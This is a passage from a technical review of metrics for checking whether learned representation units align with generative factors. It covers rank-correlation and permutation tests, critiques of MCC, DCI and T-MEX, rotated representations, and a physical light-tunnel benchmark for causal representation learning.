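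Unlike the direct test, the distance test can score a block of several units together and can handle factors that have distances but no order, such as angles. For a single unit and an ordered factor, the direct test is the better choice.

### Comparing distances in ecology and neuroscience

Ecologists have long correlated two sets of distances, for example to test whether populations that live further apart also differ more genetically. The usual significance test for such a correlation is the Mantel test.

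Neuroscientists call their version representational similarity analysis. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe software that computes the distance between every pair of recorded brain responses to a set of stimuli, then compares these distances with the ones a theory predicts. They recommend rank correlations because a brain scanner may distort the distances non-linearly. A joint distance over many channels suits their aim of comparing the overall arrangement of responses, whereas D2 makes a narrower claim about one unit.

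*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* uses a statistic very close to equation 19. For each pair of stimulus locations, the study measured the distance on the screen and the dissimilarity between a neural population's responses, then computed Spearman's coefficient between the two. To assess significance, it shuffled the location labels 1,000 times and checked whether the real coefficient exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones.

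A low distance score does not show that a unit ignores a factor. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) repeats the objection that the Mantel test measures correlation between distances and does not test whether the variables are independent. The folded unit's output, for example, depends entirely on the factor, yet its score is −0.05. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) reports simulations in which other tests of dependence had more power. It adds that the Mantel coefficient need not be zero when the covariance is zero, which is also true of the folded unit.

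### How surprising is a perfect ordering?

With only a few levels, a unit's outputs can fall into order by chance. A permutation test measures how likely this is. The experimenter shuffles the level labels and recomputes the coefficient many times, or once for every possible ordering if there are few levels. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the original, that give a coefficient at least as extreme as the original coefficient.

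For the distance test, the experimenter has to shuffle the levels rather than the pairs. Five levels form ten pairs, but the ten distances come from only five outputs, so a change in one output alters four of them. The Mantel test preserves this dependence by shuffling whole levels. *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data* loosely describes the step as shuffling the entries of the distance matrices. If someone took this literally and shuffled the ten distances separately, a perfect score would have a p-value of 1/12,600. Shuffling the levels gives 2/120, or 1/60, so the p-value from shuffling distances is 210 times too small.

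The direct test has the same limit. Five levels have 5! = 120 orderings, of which one is strictly increasing and one strictly decreasing. A perfect ordering therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017, the smallest possible with five levels. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the coefficient to 0.90. Ten orderings have a coefficient of at least 0.90 in either direction, so the unit with the small reversal has p = 10/120, or about 0.083, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

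Testing many units makes the threshold stricter. A model with ten units on a dataset with five factors has 50 unit-factor pairs, and the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

| Levels | Smallest two-sided p-value | Below 0.05? | Below 0.05/50 = 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2/120 ≈ 0.017 | yes | no |
| 6 | 2/720 ≈ 0.0028 | yes | no |
| 7 | 2/5,040 ≈ 0.0004 | yes | yes |

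Scale in dSprites has six levels, so even a unit that copies it exactly would fail the corrected test. Position has 32 levels, which is enough for an exact copy to pass.

If the units are first matched to factors, as Marconato and colleagues propose, ten matched units need only ten tests. This raises the significance threshold to 0.005, and a perfect ordering of six levels then passes. The approach is valid when the matching uses IRS, because IRS ignores the order of the levels and relabelling them would leave the matches unchanged. Matching each unit with the factor that gave the highest rank correlation would use the same data to choose the pair and to test it, so chance orderings would be more likely to pass.

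*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, corrects for many units in another way. It shuffles a known physical quantity 500 times and each time keeps only the strongest correlation with any unit. The real correlation then has to exceed these maxima. In the direct test with ten units and six levels, this method gives a perfect ordering a p-value ranging from 2/720 if all the units put the levels in the same order to 20/720 if they all order them differently. The method is never stricter than the Bonferroni correction for the units and is milder when the units resemble one another, but it can't make up for having few levels.

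All of these tests assume that every ordering of the outputs is equally likely under the null hypothesis. But most encoders respond smoothly, so neighbouring levels tend to have similar outputs even if the overall response is not monotonic. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) raises a related concern about ecological data, in which nearby sites also tend to resemble each other, and reviews earlier reports of inflated false-positive rates and low power for Mantel tests.

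Suppose a coin toss decides whether a unit's output rises or falls at each new level. With six levels there are five steps, and the probability that they all go the same way is 2/32, or about 0.06. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.0028 for the same result. A significant result on six levels is therefore weaker evidence of a systematic trend than the p-value suggests, and adding levels only helps if they are far enough apart for the steps to be informative.

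dSprites has no noise, so the experimenter can compute the response curve exactly. If the curve strictly increases over the six scales, it satisfies D2 on those scales whatever the p-value. The permutation test addresses the risk that a search through many units will turn up a few orderly curves by chance. It bears on whether the trend is likely to continue at untested levels.

### Circular and unordered factors

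Both tests need adjustment before they can be used on an angle. Suppose a unit outputs the cosine of an object's orientation, and the experimenter sets the orientation to eight directions 45° apart. The direct test gives 0.73 if the numbering of the levels starts at 90° and −0.73 if it starts at 270°, even though the starting point is arbitrary and the unit and images are unchanged.

The distance test works better, provided that the experimenter changes the first distance. For a pair of units that give the cosine and sine, equation 19 as written yields 0.64 on the eight directions, because it treats 0° and 315° as far apart although they are adjacent. Measuring each difference the short way round the circle raises the score to 1.00. The joint distance suits this case because neither unit can represent the full circle alone.

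A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so no encoder can distinguish all of their orientations from the image. An experimenter should sweep orientation separately for each shape and measure angular distance with a period of 90° for squares, 180° for ellipses and 360° for hearts.

Shape has no natural order. Squares, ellipses and hearts can be ordered in six ways, and a unit with three different outputs is perfectly monotonic under two of them. An experimenter who tried several orders would soon find one that works, and a third of arbitrary units would pass even under a single order chosen in advance. The numbers a dataset assigns to its categories don't justify using them as an order.

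Using distances doesn't solve this problem. If squares, ellipses and hearts have the codes 1, 2 and 3, then under equation 19 a heart is further from a square than an ellipse is. A one-hot representation with a unit for each shape puts all three the same distance apart, so the output distances are all tied and the coefficient is undefined, even though the code is perfectly readable. For a categorical factor, it makes more sense to check that the outputs separate the categories and that D1 holds for the block than to test monotonicity.

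### Ties, noise and tiny effects

Ties between outputs lower the direct coefficient, but not by much. The unit that levels off, with outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 at six levels, violates D2 because it cannot distinguish the three highest levels, yet its Spearman coefficient is still 0.94. A unit that outputs 0 at five levels and 1 at the last scores 0.65, though it only separates the last level from the rest. If the application needs strict monotonicity, the experimenter should count ties between neighbouring levels separately. It also helps to choose a tolerance beforehand, since a computer will treat outputs that differ only in the seventh decimal place as distinct, even though they look the same on a display.

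Noise, by contrast, can make true increases look like reversals. Suppose a unit's true mean rises by 0.1 between two neighbouring levels, and its individual outputs have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent images per level, the estimated means are in the wrong order 24% of the time. With 1,000 images, this falls to about 1.3%. These errors can only lower the coefficient of a strictly increasing unit, so a unit that scores slightly below 1 may still be strictly increasing but tested on too few images.

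Sweeps reduce noise without requiring more images. They keep the same shapes in the same places at every level, so any additive effect of the other factors on the output cancels out when one compares levels. With new random images at each level, differences in position or shape would add to the variation. Repeating the calculation on fresh sets of sweeps shows how stable the coefficient is.

Rank correlations ignore the size of a response. A unit's output might range from 0 to 1 with position and also rise by 0.001 from the smallest scale to the largest, and the direct test would give 1.00 for both factors. Matching the unit with position first prevents the scale result from being mistaken for a discovery, but it does not help with an inactive unit, which can also have a perfect IRS. One remedy is to divide the range of the response curve by the unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset,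 report this ratio next to the coefficient, and discard units that hardly vary, as the FactorVAE test does.

### Reversals hidden by averaging

Marconato and colleagues say in the text that the other factors stay fixed, but the expectation in Equation 19 includes only an intervention on G_i, which would average over the others. The two readings give the same result if D1 holds exactly, but can differ otherwise.

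For the unit M = x(y − 0.2), where x and y are positions with 32 levels from 0 to 1, as in dSprites, averaging over y hides a reversal in the response to x. The averaged response is 0.3x, which rises steadily and scores 1.00 on the direct test. But at the seven lowest levels of y, which cover 22% of all positions, y − 0.2 is negative and the output falls as x increases.

Computing a separate coefficient for each sweep reveals the problem. The coefficient is 1 at 25 levels of y and −1 at the other seven, with an average of 0.56. The distance test would miss the reversal even if applied to each sweep separately. It would score 1.00 at all 32 levels, because each response is a straight line and distances have no sign.

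An experimenter should therefore report the distribution of the direct coefficient over sweeps, including the share of sweeps that run in the minority direction. This is easy for dSprites, but Marconato and colleagues warn in the journal version of their paper that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so estimates need bounds in practice. With eight factors of ten levels each, each factor has ten million possible sweeps. If 300 sweeps drawn at random contain no reversal, one can still be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all sweeps contain one. Finding rarer reversals would need a larger sample or a targeted search.

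### Kendall's coefficient and isotonic regression

Kendall's τ relates more naturally to D2 because D2 is a condition on pairs of levels. If no outputs are tied, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs that increase. The unit with the small reversal has τ = 0.8, so 90% of its pairs increase. If there are ties, applying the same formula to tau-a, the variant that divides by the total number of pairs, gives exactly the pairwise measure that *DiffAuction* uses.

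The variants treat ties differently. For the unit that levels off, tau-a is 0.80 and tau-b, which adjusts for ties, is 0.89. Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a for comparing theories when some of them predict tied distances, because the other coefficients are more likely to rank an oversimplified theory above the true one. Tau-a is also the safer choice for D2, which counts a tie as a failure, because tau-a is never larger in absolute value than tau-b.

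Replacing Spearman's coefficient with Kendall's does not fix the distance test. With five equally spaced levels, tied distances limit tau-a to 0.78. The linear unit and the slightly curved one both reach this limit, an improvement on Spearman's coefficient, which gives them different scores. But tau-a still wrongly ranks the unit with the small reversal (0.64) above the steepening unit (0.56).

Both rank coefficients also ignore how far the output drops when it reverses. Isotonic regression takes the size of these drops into account. It finds the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest sum of squared differences from the observed means, and that sum measures how far the response is from monotonic. Wherever a value is lower than the one before, the procedure merges the two and replaces both with their average. It continues merging until no value is lower than the one before, with every value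 in a merged group set to the group's average. To allow for units whose output decreases as the factor increases, one also fits a non-increasing sequence and keeps the better fit.

For the outputs 0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.6 and 3.5, the procedure replaces the last two values with 3.55. The squared error is 0.005, compared with a total variation around the mean of 9.81, so the fit explains 99.9% of the variation. The table adds a unit whose outputs have the same ranks but a much deeper reversal:

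| Mean outputs | Spearman | Kendall | Share explained by isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.6, 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 99.9% |
| 0, 10, 20, 40, 21 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 0 | 36% |

Someone who accepts approximate alignment would probably accept the second unit and reject the third, and only the isotonic fit distinguishes them. However, the folded unit still scores 36%, because a non-decreasing curve can stay flat over the first four levels and then follow the final rise, so zero is not the natural baseline. The fit also allows flat stretches, which D2 forbids, and, as with the rank coefficients, a tiny but orderly response gets a perfect score. Fits to shuffled levels provide a baseline, though the earlier doubts about smooth curves still apply.

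For an ordered factor, an experimenter can sensibly combine the direct coefficient to find the direction of the trend, the isotonic fit to measure the depth of any reversal, and the range of the curve to measure the size of the effect. These take little extra effort to calculate once the sweeps are done.

### Published uses

Literature searches found no published study that applies equation 19 to a trained model. Marconato and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and its main text reports no experiments. There are therefore no typical scores for comparison, or evidence of how the distance test behaves on real units.

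Related studies use Spearman's coefficient without sweeping one factor at a time. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) correlates the sum of the learned units with the sum of the true factors across samples, and *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) correlates true variables with predictions made from groups of units. Correlating sums can miss a swap between two factors, and a trained predictor can recover a factor from a unit with a folded response if another unit in the group supplies the missing information. Neither method can replace sweeping one factor and measuring one unit's response.

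## Checking the metrics on encoders with known flaws

When two metrics disagree about a trained encoder, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows exactly what the encoder has learned. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a formula instead of a trained encoder. They draw factor values at random, compute the units from them, and score the result. Since they know how well the units represent the factors, they can attribute a wrong score to the metric. Carbonneau and colleagues used the same approach with independent factors, while Joshi, Saulus and colleagues also vary how the factors depend on each other.

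### Four kinds of factors and nine encoders

Joshi and colleagues explain their factor distributions with a resistor circuit whose four factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage.

| Factors | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | each varies on its own | separate sources set temperature and current |
| Correlated | they vary together, but none determines another | a thermostat links temperature and current |
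| Single-factor constraint | one factor is an exact function of another | resistance depends on temperature |
| Multi-factor constraint | one factor is an exact function of several others | voltage = current × resistance |

The two physical laws leave only two of the four factors free to vary. An encoder with one unit for temperature and one for current therefore loses no information, even though it has no unit for resistance or voltage.

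The encoders range from perfect copies to pure noise:

| Encoder | Units |
|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | one multiple of each factor |
| Curved copies | one invertible function of each factor, such as its cube |
| Linear mixtures | as many weighted sums as factors |
| Dropped factors | rescaled copies of only some factors |
| Duplicates | several rescaled copies of each factor |
| Curved copies with extras | one curved copy of each factor, plus units that can mix factors |
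| Surplus mixtures | more weighted sums than factors |
| Split codes | several units per factor, such as its sine and cosine |
| Noise | random numbers unrelated to the factors |

Most experiments use five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds. The metrics fall into four families:

- correlation: the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), with Pearson's, Spearman's or a more flexible coefficient
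- regression: DCI disentanglement and R², here for predictions of the factors from all the units
- mutual information: the mutual information gap and a newer set of scores called InfoMEC
- conditional independence: T-MEX, a count of failed independence checks

Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on learning causal or independent factors. MCC was the most common metric, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. R² cannot show whether each unit follows one factor, because a regression can undo a linear mixture of factors and give the representation a perfect score.

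### Computing MCC

MCC measures how well factors and units pair off:

MCC = (1/n) × max_π Σ_i |corr(G_i, M_π(i))|

Here n is the number of factors, and π assigns a different unit to each factor. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record all the factors and units for N samples.
2. Compute the correlation between every factor and every unit, and drop the signs.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the largest total correlation.
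4. Divide this total by the number of matched pairs.

The Pearson version uses the recorded values, and the Spearman version uses their ranks across the samples. Five factors can be matched to five units in 120 ways, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all.

Suppose that G_1 takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five images and G_2 takes the values 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4, so the two are uncorrelated. An encoder computes M_1 = −2G_2 and M_2 = G_1³. The absolute correlations are:

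| | M_1, Pearson | M_2, Pearson | M_1, Spearman | M_2, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G_1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| G_2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |

Matching G_1 with M_1 and G_2 with M_2 gives a Pearson total of 0.04. The other matching gives 1.94, so the Pearson MCC is 1.94/2 = 0.97. The Spearman MCC is 1 because cubing numbers doesn't change their order.

The rank tests on sweeps change one factor at a time, but here all the factors vary at once, so the Spearman coefficient falls if another factor disturbs the order. If every factor has a unit and there is plenty of data, a Spearman MCC of exactly 1 is good evidence for both D1 and D2. Scores slightly below 1 are harder to interpret.

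### Correlated factors

Let G_1 and G_2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the encoder mix them symmetrically, with M_1 = G_1 + εG_2 and M_2 = εG_1 + G_2 for some ε between 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues derive the Pearson correlation between each unit and its matched factor:

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With only these two factors, this is also the MCC. For ε = 0.5 it gives:

| Correlation between the factors | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
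|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The encoder is the same in every column. When the factors are strongly correlated, G_2 is almost a copy of G_1, so adding half of it to M_1 barely changes M_1's correlation with G_1. The score approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. In the study's experiments, the MCC of mixed encoders reached 0.97.

Joshi and colleagues state this limit for linear mixtures in general, but it doesn't hold for an encoder that outputs the sum and difference of two factors. If the factors are nearly equal, their shared part cancels in the difference, which then correlates weakly with both. The encoder's MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9. Correlation between factors can therefore lower a mixed encoder's score as well as raise it.

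DCI disentanglement was close to zero for most linear mixtures. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because the units still contain all the information about the factors. But a low score is correct if the goal is to name single units.

Some metrics also gave low scores to clean copies. The mutual information gap fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose to 0.99. If size and position are strongly correlated, the position unit carries almost as much information about size as the size unit does, so the gap shrinks.

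Exact constraints cause a similar error in DCI. If G_2 = G_1³, a flexible regression can predict either factor from either of their units, so it may split the importance between them. If it splits the importance evenly and there are five factors, each of these two units scores 1 − log 2/log 5 = 0.57, and the average over five perfect units is 0.83. With 20 factors the average is 0.98, because the two affected units count for less. DCI also dipped in the experiments, and the dip shrank as the number of factors grew.

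The study's comparison of different amounts of mixing is less convincing. Joshi and colleagues control the mixing through the condition number, the ratio of the encoder's largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, their formula produces a random rotation, which can mix the factors completely, although they describe this case as equivalent to clean copies. Rescaled copies can have a condition number of 50 without mixing anything. Their finding that MCC varied with the factors' correlation and not with the condition number therefore doesn't show that MCC is insensitive to mixing.

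### Too few units, or too many

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of missing factors by starting with clean copies of ten independent factors and removing units. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one unit was left, because their version averages over matched pairs and ignores unmatched factors. Dividing by the number of factors instead would have given 0.1 with one unit left. R² fell roughly in proportion to the number of factors left.

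The study proves that DCI disentanglement stays at 1 with enough data, because no unit helps to predict a missing factor and the factor drops out of the average. In the experiment, however, the score declined steadily, possibly because tree-based programs often rescale the importances for each factor to sum to 1. A missing factor would then add a full share of meaningless importance, spread over the remaining units.

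Surplus units cause different errors. When the encoder splits each factor among several units, no single unit is enough to recover it. The Pearson MCC was about 0.85 for sine and cosine codes, which use two units per factor. It fell to about 0.65 with ten units per factor, each active only in its own part of the range. DCI stayed near 1 because it doesn't require one-to-one pairs. Each of these units follows a single factor, so the high DCI score is correct for D1, but the codes may still violate D2.

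For linear mixtures with more units than factors, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. The higher score is misleading because every unit still mixed factors. Chance alignment probably explains much of the increase. If each unit mixes two factors in a random direction, the unit closest to a given factor is typically about 30° away from it when there are two units, and about 4° away when there are 20. A regression can predict the factors mainly from the few units that happen to align closely with a single factor, and DCI gives little weight to the rest.

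All the main metrics stayed stable only when the surplus units were duplicates. The metrics still distinguished clean encoders from mixed ones with 20 factors, twice as many units, and 1,600 samples.

### The score of pure noise

If the units are pure noise, their sample correlations with the factors are close to zero but not exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The matching in MCC then picks out the largest. For k units, Joshi and colleagues estimate that this gives an average score of at least about √(2 ln k / N). They report the following for noise:

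| Units divided by samples | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated minimum | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Reported MCC | about 0.3 | about 0.5 | about 0.83 | about 0.95 |

They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever there is more than one unit per ten samples. But this rule doesn't follow from their formula, because the score depends on the number of units as well as the ratio. With half as many units as samples, the formula gives 0.48 for ten units but only 0.08 for 1,000 units. They also warn about language models with 4,096 units and a few hundred samples, but for 400 samples the formula gives about 0.20, which is far from convincing.

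The reported scores also look too high. All four estimates in the table correspond to ten units, and with 20 samples the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4. Four samples would produce a score of 0.83, so the program may have computed MCC on a held-out fifth of the data. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a noise encoder of the same size alongside the real one. This is still sound advice, and it makes a fixed threshold unnecessary.

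R² stayed near zero for noise because it tests predictions on new samples. DCI was moderately inflated when samples were scarce.

### Which failures would interventions remove?

Joshi and colleagues don't test interventions, but we can infer from their results what would change if an experimenter set every factor independently. Correlations between factors would no longer raise the MCC of a mixture or lower the mutual information gap of a clean copy. But the symmetric mixture with ε = 0.5 would still have an MCC of 0.89, which many readers would take for a good score. Its IRS would be only 0.67 for evenly spaced factors, the same as for the earlier unit that mixed size and colour.

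Exact constraints are harder to remove. An experimenter can vary resistance at a fixed temperature by swapping the resistor, but cannot choose current, resistance and voltage independently, because any two determine the third. If one factor is a position and another is the logarithm of that position, no intervention can change one without changing the other.

The problems with missing factors and surplus units would remain, since they appeared in experiments with independent factors. Noise would still raise MCC, although an experimenter who can generate images at will can reduce this effect by taking more samples.

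### Matching units to concepts without interventions

The matching step in MCC is also useful by itself. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* covers the case where someone has a trained encoder and a few images labelled with human concepts, but cannot intervene. They can find the unit for each concept by computing Spearman's coefficient between every concept and every unit, then choosing the one-to-one matching with the largest total. This is the MCC calculation, except that it returns the matching instead of the average.

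In the paper, Spearman matching is a baseline for a method based on the Group Lasso. That method predicts each concept from all the units together, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unnecessary units to zero. It then matches concepts to units by the size of the remaining coefficients. Because each regression includes all the units, a unit that is merely correlated with the right one is less likely to be matched to the concept.

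One experiment used rendered 3D objects with varying position, rotation, colour and lighting, and an encoder called CITRIS-VAE. The table gives the share of concepts matched with the wrong unit or group of units, averaged over 50 random seeds:

| Labelled images | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Group Lasso, linear | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
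| Separate neural networks | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The networks made the fewest errors but took about 100 times as much computing time as the Group Lasso. Spearman matching probably needed more labels partly because the encoder uses several units per concept, and the experimenters added these units together before computing the correlation. Units that move in opposite directions can cancel in the sum. Also, many of the concepts are angles, and the sum of an angle's sine and cosine rises and falls over a full turn, so its rank correlation with the angle can be weak.

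Spearman matching did better on simulated time series. For an encoder called DMS-VAE, its error was 0.06 with ten labels and 0.00 with 100. But the matching treated as correct came from Pearson correlations on the test set, so a low error mainly shows that two correlation-based methods agree.

A correctly matched unit can also be a poor predictor of its concept. With 10,000 labels on the same time series, another encoder, iVAE, had zero matching error, yet even the best predictions from its matched units explained only 31% of the concepts' variance. Matching picks the best available unit for each concept, and that unit can still be noisy or mix in other concepts.

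### T-MEX: independence given the other factors

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes a metric for correlated factors that doesn't require interventions. Yao, Huang and colleagues object that MCC reaches its maximum of 1 for certain mixtures. By the formula above, this happens only in the limit of perfect correlation, but scores of 0.99 are high enough to make the concern reasonable.

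Their test-based measurement exclusivity score, T-MEX, starts from a table of which factors each unit should depend on. For every unit M_j and factor G_i, a statistical test then checks whether M_j is independent of G_i once all the other factors are known:

1. Write 1 in the expected table if M_j should depend on G_i, and 0 otherwise.
2. Test the independence of M_j and G_i given the other factors. Write 1 in a second table if the test rejects independence, and 0 otherwise.
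3. Count the cells in which the two tables differ. This count is the score, so lower is better.

In the earlier example where colour and size agree in 90% of images, the average output of a unit that copies size differs greatly between the two colours. But among images of the same size, its output is the same for both colours, so T-MEX correctly treats it as independent of colour.

Even perfect units don't always score 0, because tests make mistakes. If a test wrongly rejects independence with probability of at most α and detects a real dependence with probability of at least β, the expected score of perfect units is at most

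α × (number of 0s in the expected table) + (1 − β) × (number of 1s)

For five units that each follow a different factor, the expected table has 20 zeros and five ones. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the limit is 20 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 errors out of 25. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests use the same dataset.

Their simulation used a representation that should follow G_1 and ignore two related factors, G_2 and G_3. Model A was well trained and model B insufficiently trained. For model C, they took the representation from A and deliberately mixed in G_2 and G_3. The scores are averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations:

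| Model | T-MEX | R² for G_1 | R² for G_2 | R² for G_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A predicts G_2 and G_3 well only because they are correlated with G_1. As a result, model C might seem to ignore these two factors better than A does if R² were the only metric, but T-MEX detects C's unwanted dependence on both every time.

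In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues used classifiers of grooming behaviour in ant videos to estimate the effect of a pathogen. Among models with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 1 gave significantly more biased estimates than those with a T-MEX of 0 (p = 0.0047). The score therefore has some practical use outside simulations.

T-MEX is closely related to D1 and has the weaknesses of any yes/no test. With enough data, it penalizes G_1 + 0.01G_2 as heavily as an equal mixture, and with little data, it can pass a badly mixed unit because it fails to detect the mixture. The score also ignores the shape of the response. The test also fails when one factor exactly determines another. If temperature determines resistance, then resistance is fixed once temperature is known, so even a perfect resistance unit appears not to depend on resistance.

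Joshi and colleagues' summary table describes T-MEX as measuring responses to interventions, but Yao and colleagues designed it for ordinary observations.

### The objection from rotated representations

In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) argue that for many later tasks it doesn't matter which unit contains which factor, although all the tests of single units assume that it does. Suppose that one encoder outputs the positions x and y, and a second outputs (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The second representation is the first rotated by 45° and then reflected. It contains the same information, changes in x and y still move it in perpendicular directions, and a linear model can use either representation equally well. However, when x and y are independent and take evenly spaced values, the second representation has an MCC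 of 0.71 and an IRS of 0.5 for each unit, and is completely entangled according to DCI.

Geyer and colleagues propose importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO), which measures whether different factors occupy perpendicular directions. They train networks to predict each factor from fewer and fewer directions in the representation, removing the least useful direction each time. A direction's weight reflects how much worse the predictions become without it. If each factor has a single direction, the score for a pair of factors is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Perpendicular directions score 1, and directions 60° apart score 0.75.

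In one synthetic experiment with ten units and five factors, a random rotation lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21, while IWO stayed at 0.98. Geyer and colleagues then trained 2,160 variational autoencoders on six datasets and used the representations to predict the factors. On dSprites, the correlation with logistic regression performance was 0.58 for IWO and 0.38 for DCI. For random forests, it was 0.55 for IWO and 0.94 for DCI. Random forests split the data on one unit at a time, so they perform better when each factor has its own unit. For neural networks, IWO's advantage was less consistent, and on the coloured version of dSprites both metrics had a correlation of −0.25.

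The objection holds for prediction but not for alignment, which is meant to let a person name each unit. In the rotated representation, both units change when either x or y changes, so neither can be called "x". An explanation that cites one unit's value would combine the two positions, even if a classifier could separate them well.

Geyer and colleagues point out that someone with access to the factors can rotate an orthogonal representation so that each factor has its own unit. This makes a rotated encoder easy to repair, but the rotation then becomes part of the encoder, so the experimenter should choose it on one set of images and test the resulting units for D1 and D2 on another. IWO cannot replace this test, because its networks can also predict a factor from a curved or folded response.

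## A test on a physical light experiment

Drawn shapes and formula encoders leave out the noise and optical quirks of real measurements. Real datasets contain both, but usually nobody knows the true factors behind them. To address this, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, which they describe in *The Causal Chambers*. An experimenter can set the inputs to each device, and the physics is well understood. Causal representation learning methods try to recover factors that may affect one another, and some also try to recover the causal graph that connects them. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three of these methods on a light tunnel, and all three failed to recover the factors.

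### The light tunnel

The tunnel is a long box with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Light from the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs passes through two linear polarisers, filters that let through only light vibrating in one direction. Motors rotate the polarisers, and sensors measure their angles. Other sensors measure the lamp's electric current and the visible and infrared light before, between and after the polarisers.

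An experimenter can set 32 of the tunnel's 41 numerical and categorical variables, including sensor settings such as exposure time. The benchmark uses five inputs as its generative factors:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Red, green and blue brightness | whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each colour |
| Angles of the first and second polarisers | −180° to 180° for each, in steps of 0.1° |

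To run an experiment, the user writes a protocol that lists when to set each input, what value to give it, and when to measure. The onboard computer follows the protocol without supervision and can collect tens of thousands of images a day. The data files store the input settings next to the readings, so the true factor values are always known.

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann also supply a causal graph of the device, which they checked with randomised experiments. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first changes the distribution of later measurements of the second. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because an effect may be too small to detect.

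### Why the methods should have worked

The images depend on the inputs in a simple way. Pixel intensities rise roughly linearly with the lamp settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor of cos²(θ_1 − θ_2), where θ_1 and θ_2 are their angles (Malus' law). A small neural network can imitate the images closely, and Gamella, Bing and Runge state that different inputs always produce different images. They therefore expected a general-purpose method to succeed.

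They also checked that the images contain enough information to recover the inputs. This was necessary because, under Malus' law, the dimming depends only on the difference between the polarisers' angles, so turning both by 10° leaves it unchanged. A small network trained on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs predicted the inputs of 500 other images with an R² of 0.976 on one of the benchmark's datasets and 0.914 on another. The network must therefore have used other traces of the angles, perhaps reflections from the polariser frames.

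The device differs from most synthetic benchmarks in its noise. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second. This flicker interferes with the camera and light sensors, which also add their own errors. For the camera, the relative strength of these two noise sources depends on the polarisers. The same inputs can therefore give different images, and the noise is not simply a random amount added to a fixed image.

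### Three methods and their data

The methods need different data and aim at different results, so the benchmark judges each one by the metrics from its original paper.

| Method | Main assumptions | Data | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL (Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) | linear causal rules with Gaussian noise; no noise in the images; an intervention on each factor | 60,000 images | MCC, errors in the causal graph |
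| Multiview CRL (Yao and colleagues, 2024) | smooth factor distributions; several kinds of observation that share factors; a smooth, invertible relation between factors and observations | 60,000 images with sensor readings | R² |
| CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues, 2022) | factors that depend only on the previous time step; known intervention targets | a sequence of 100,000 steps | R², Spearman's coefficient |

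For contrastive CRL, a software causal model computed the five inputs and the tunnel then applied them. The experimenters collected 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each input. Unlike do(G_i = g), these interventions add a constant to the factor's rule, so the factor still responds to its causes. The constant is between 1 and 2 in size and the rule's noise has a variance between 1 and 2, so the shift is 0.7 to 2 standard deviations of the noise. The values with and without an intervention overlap heavily.

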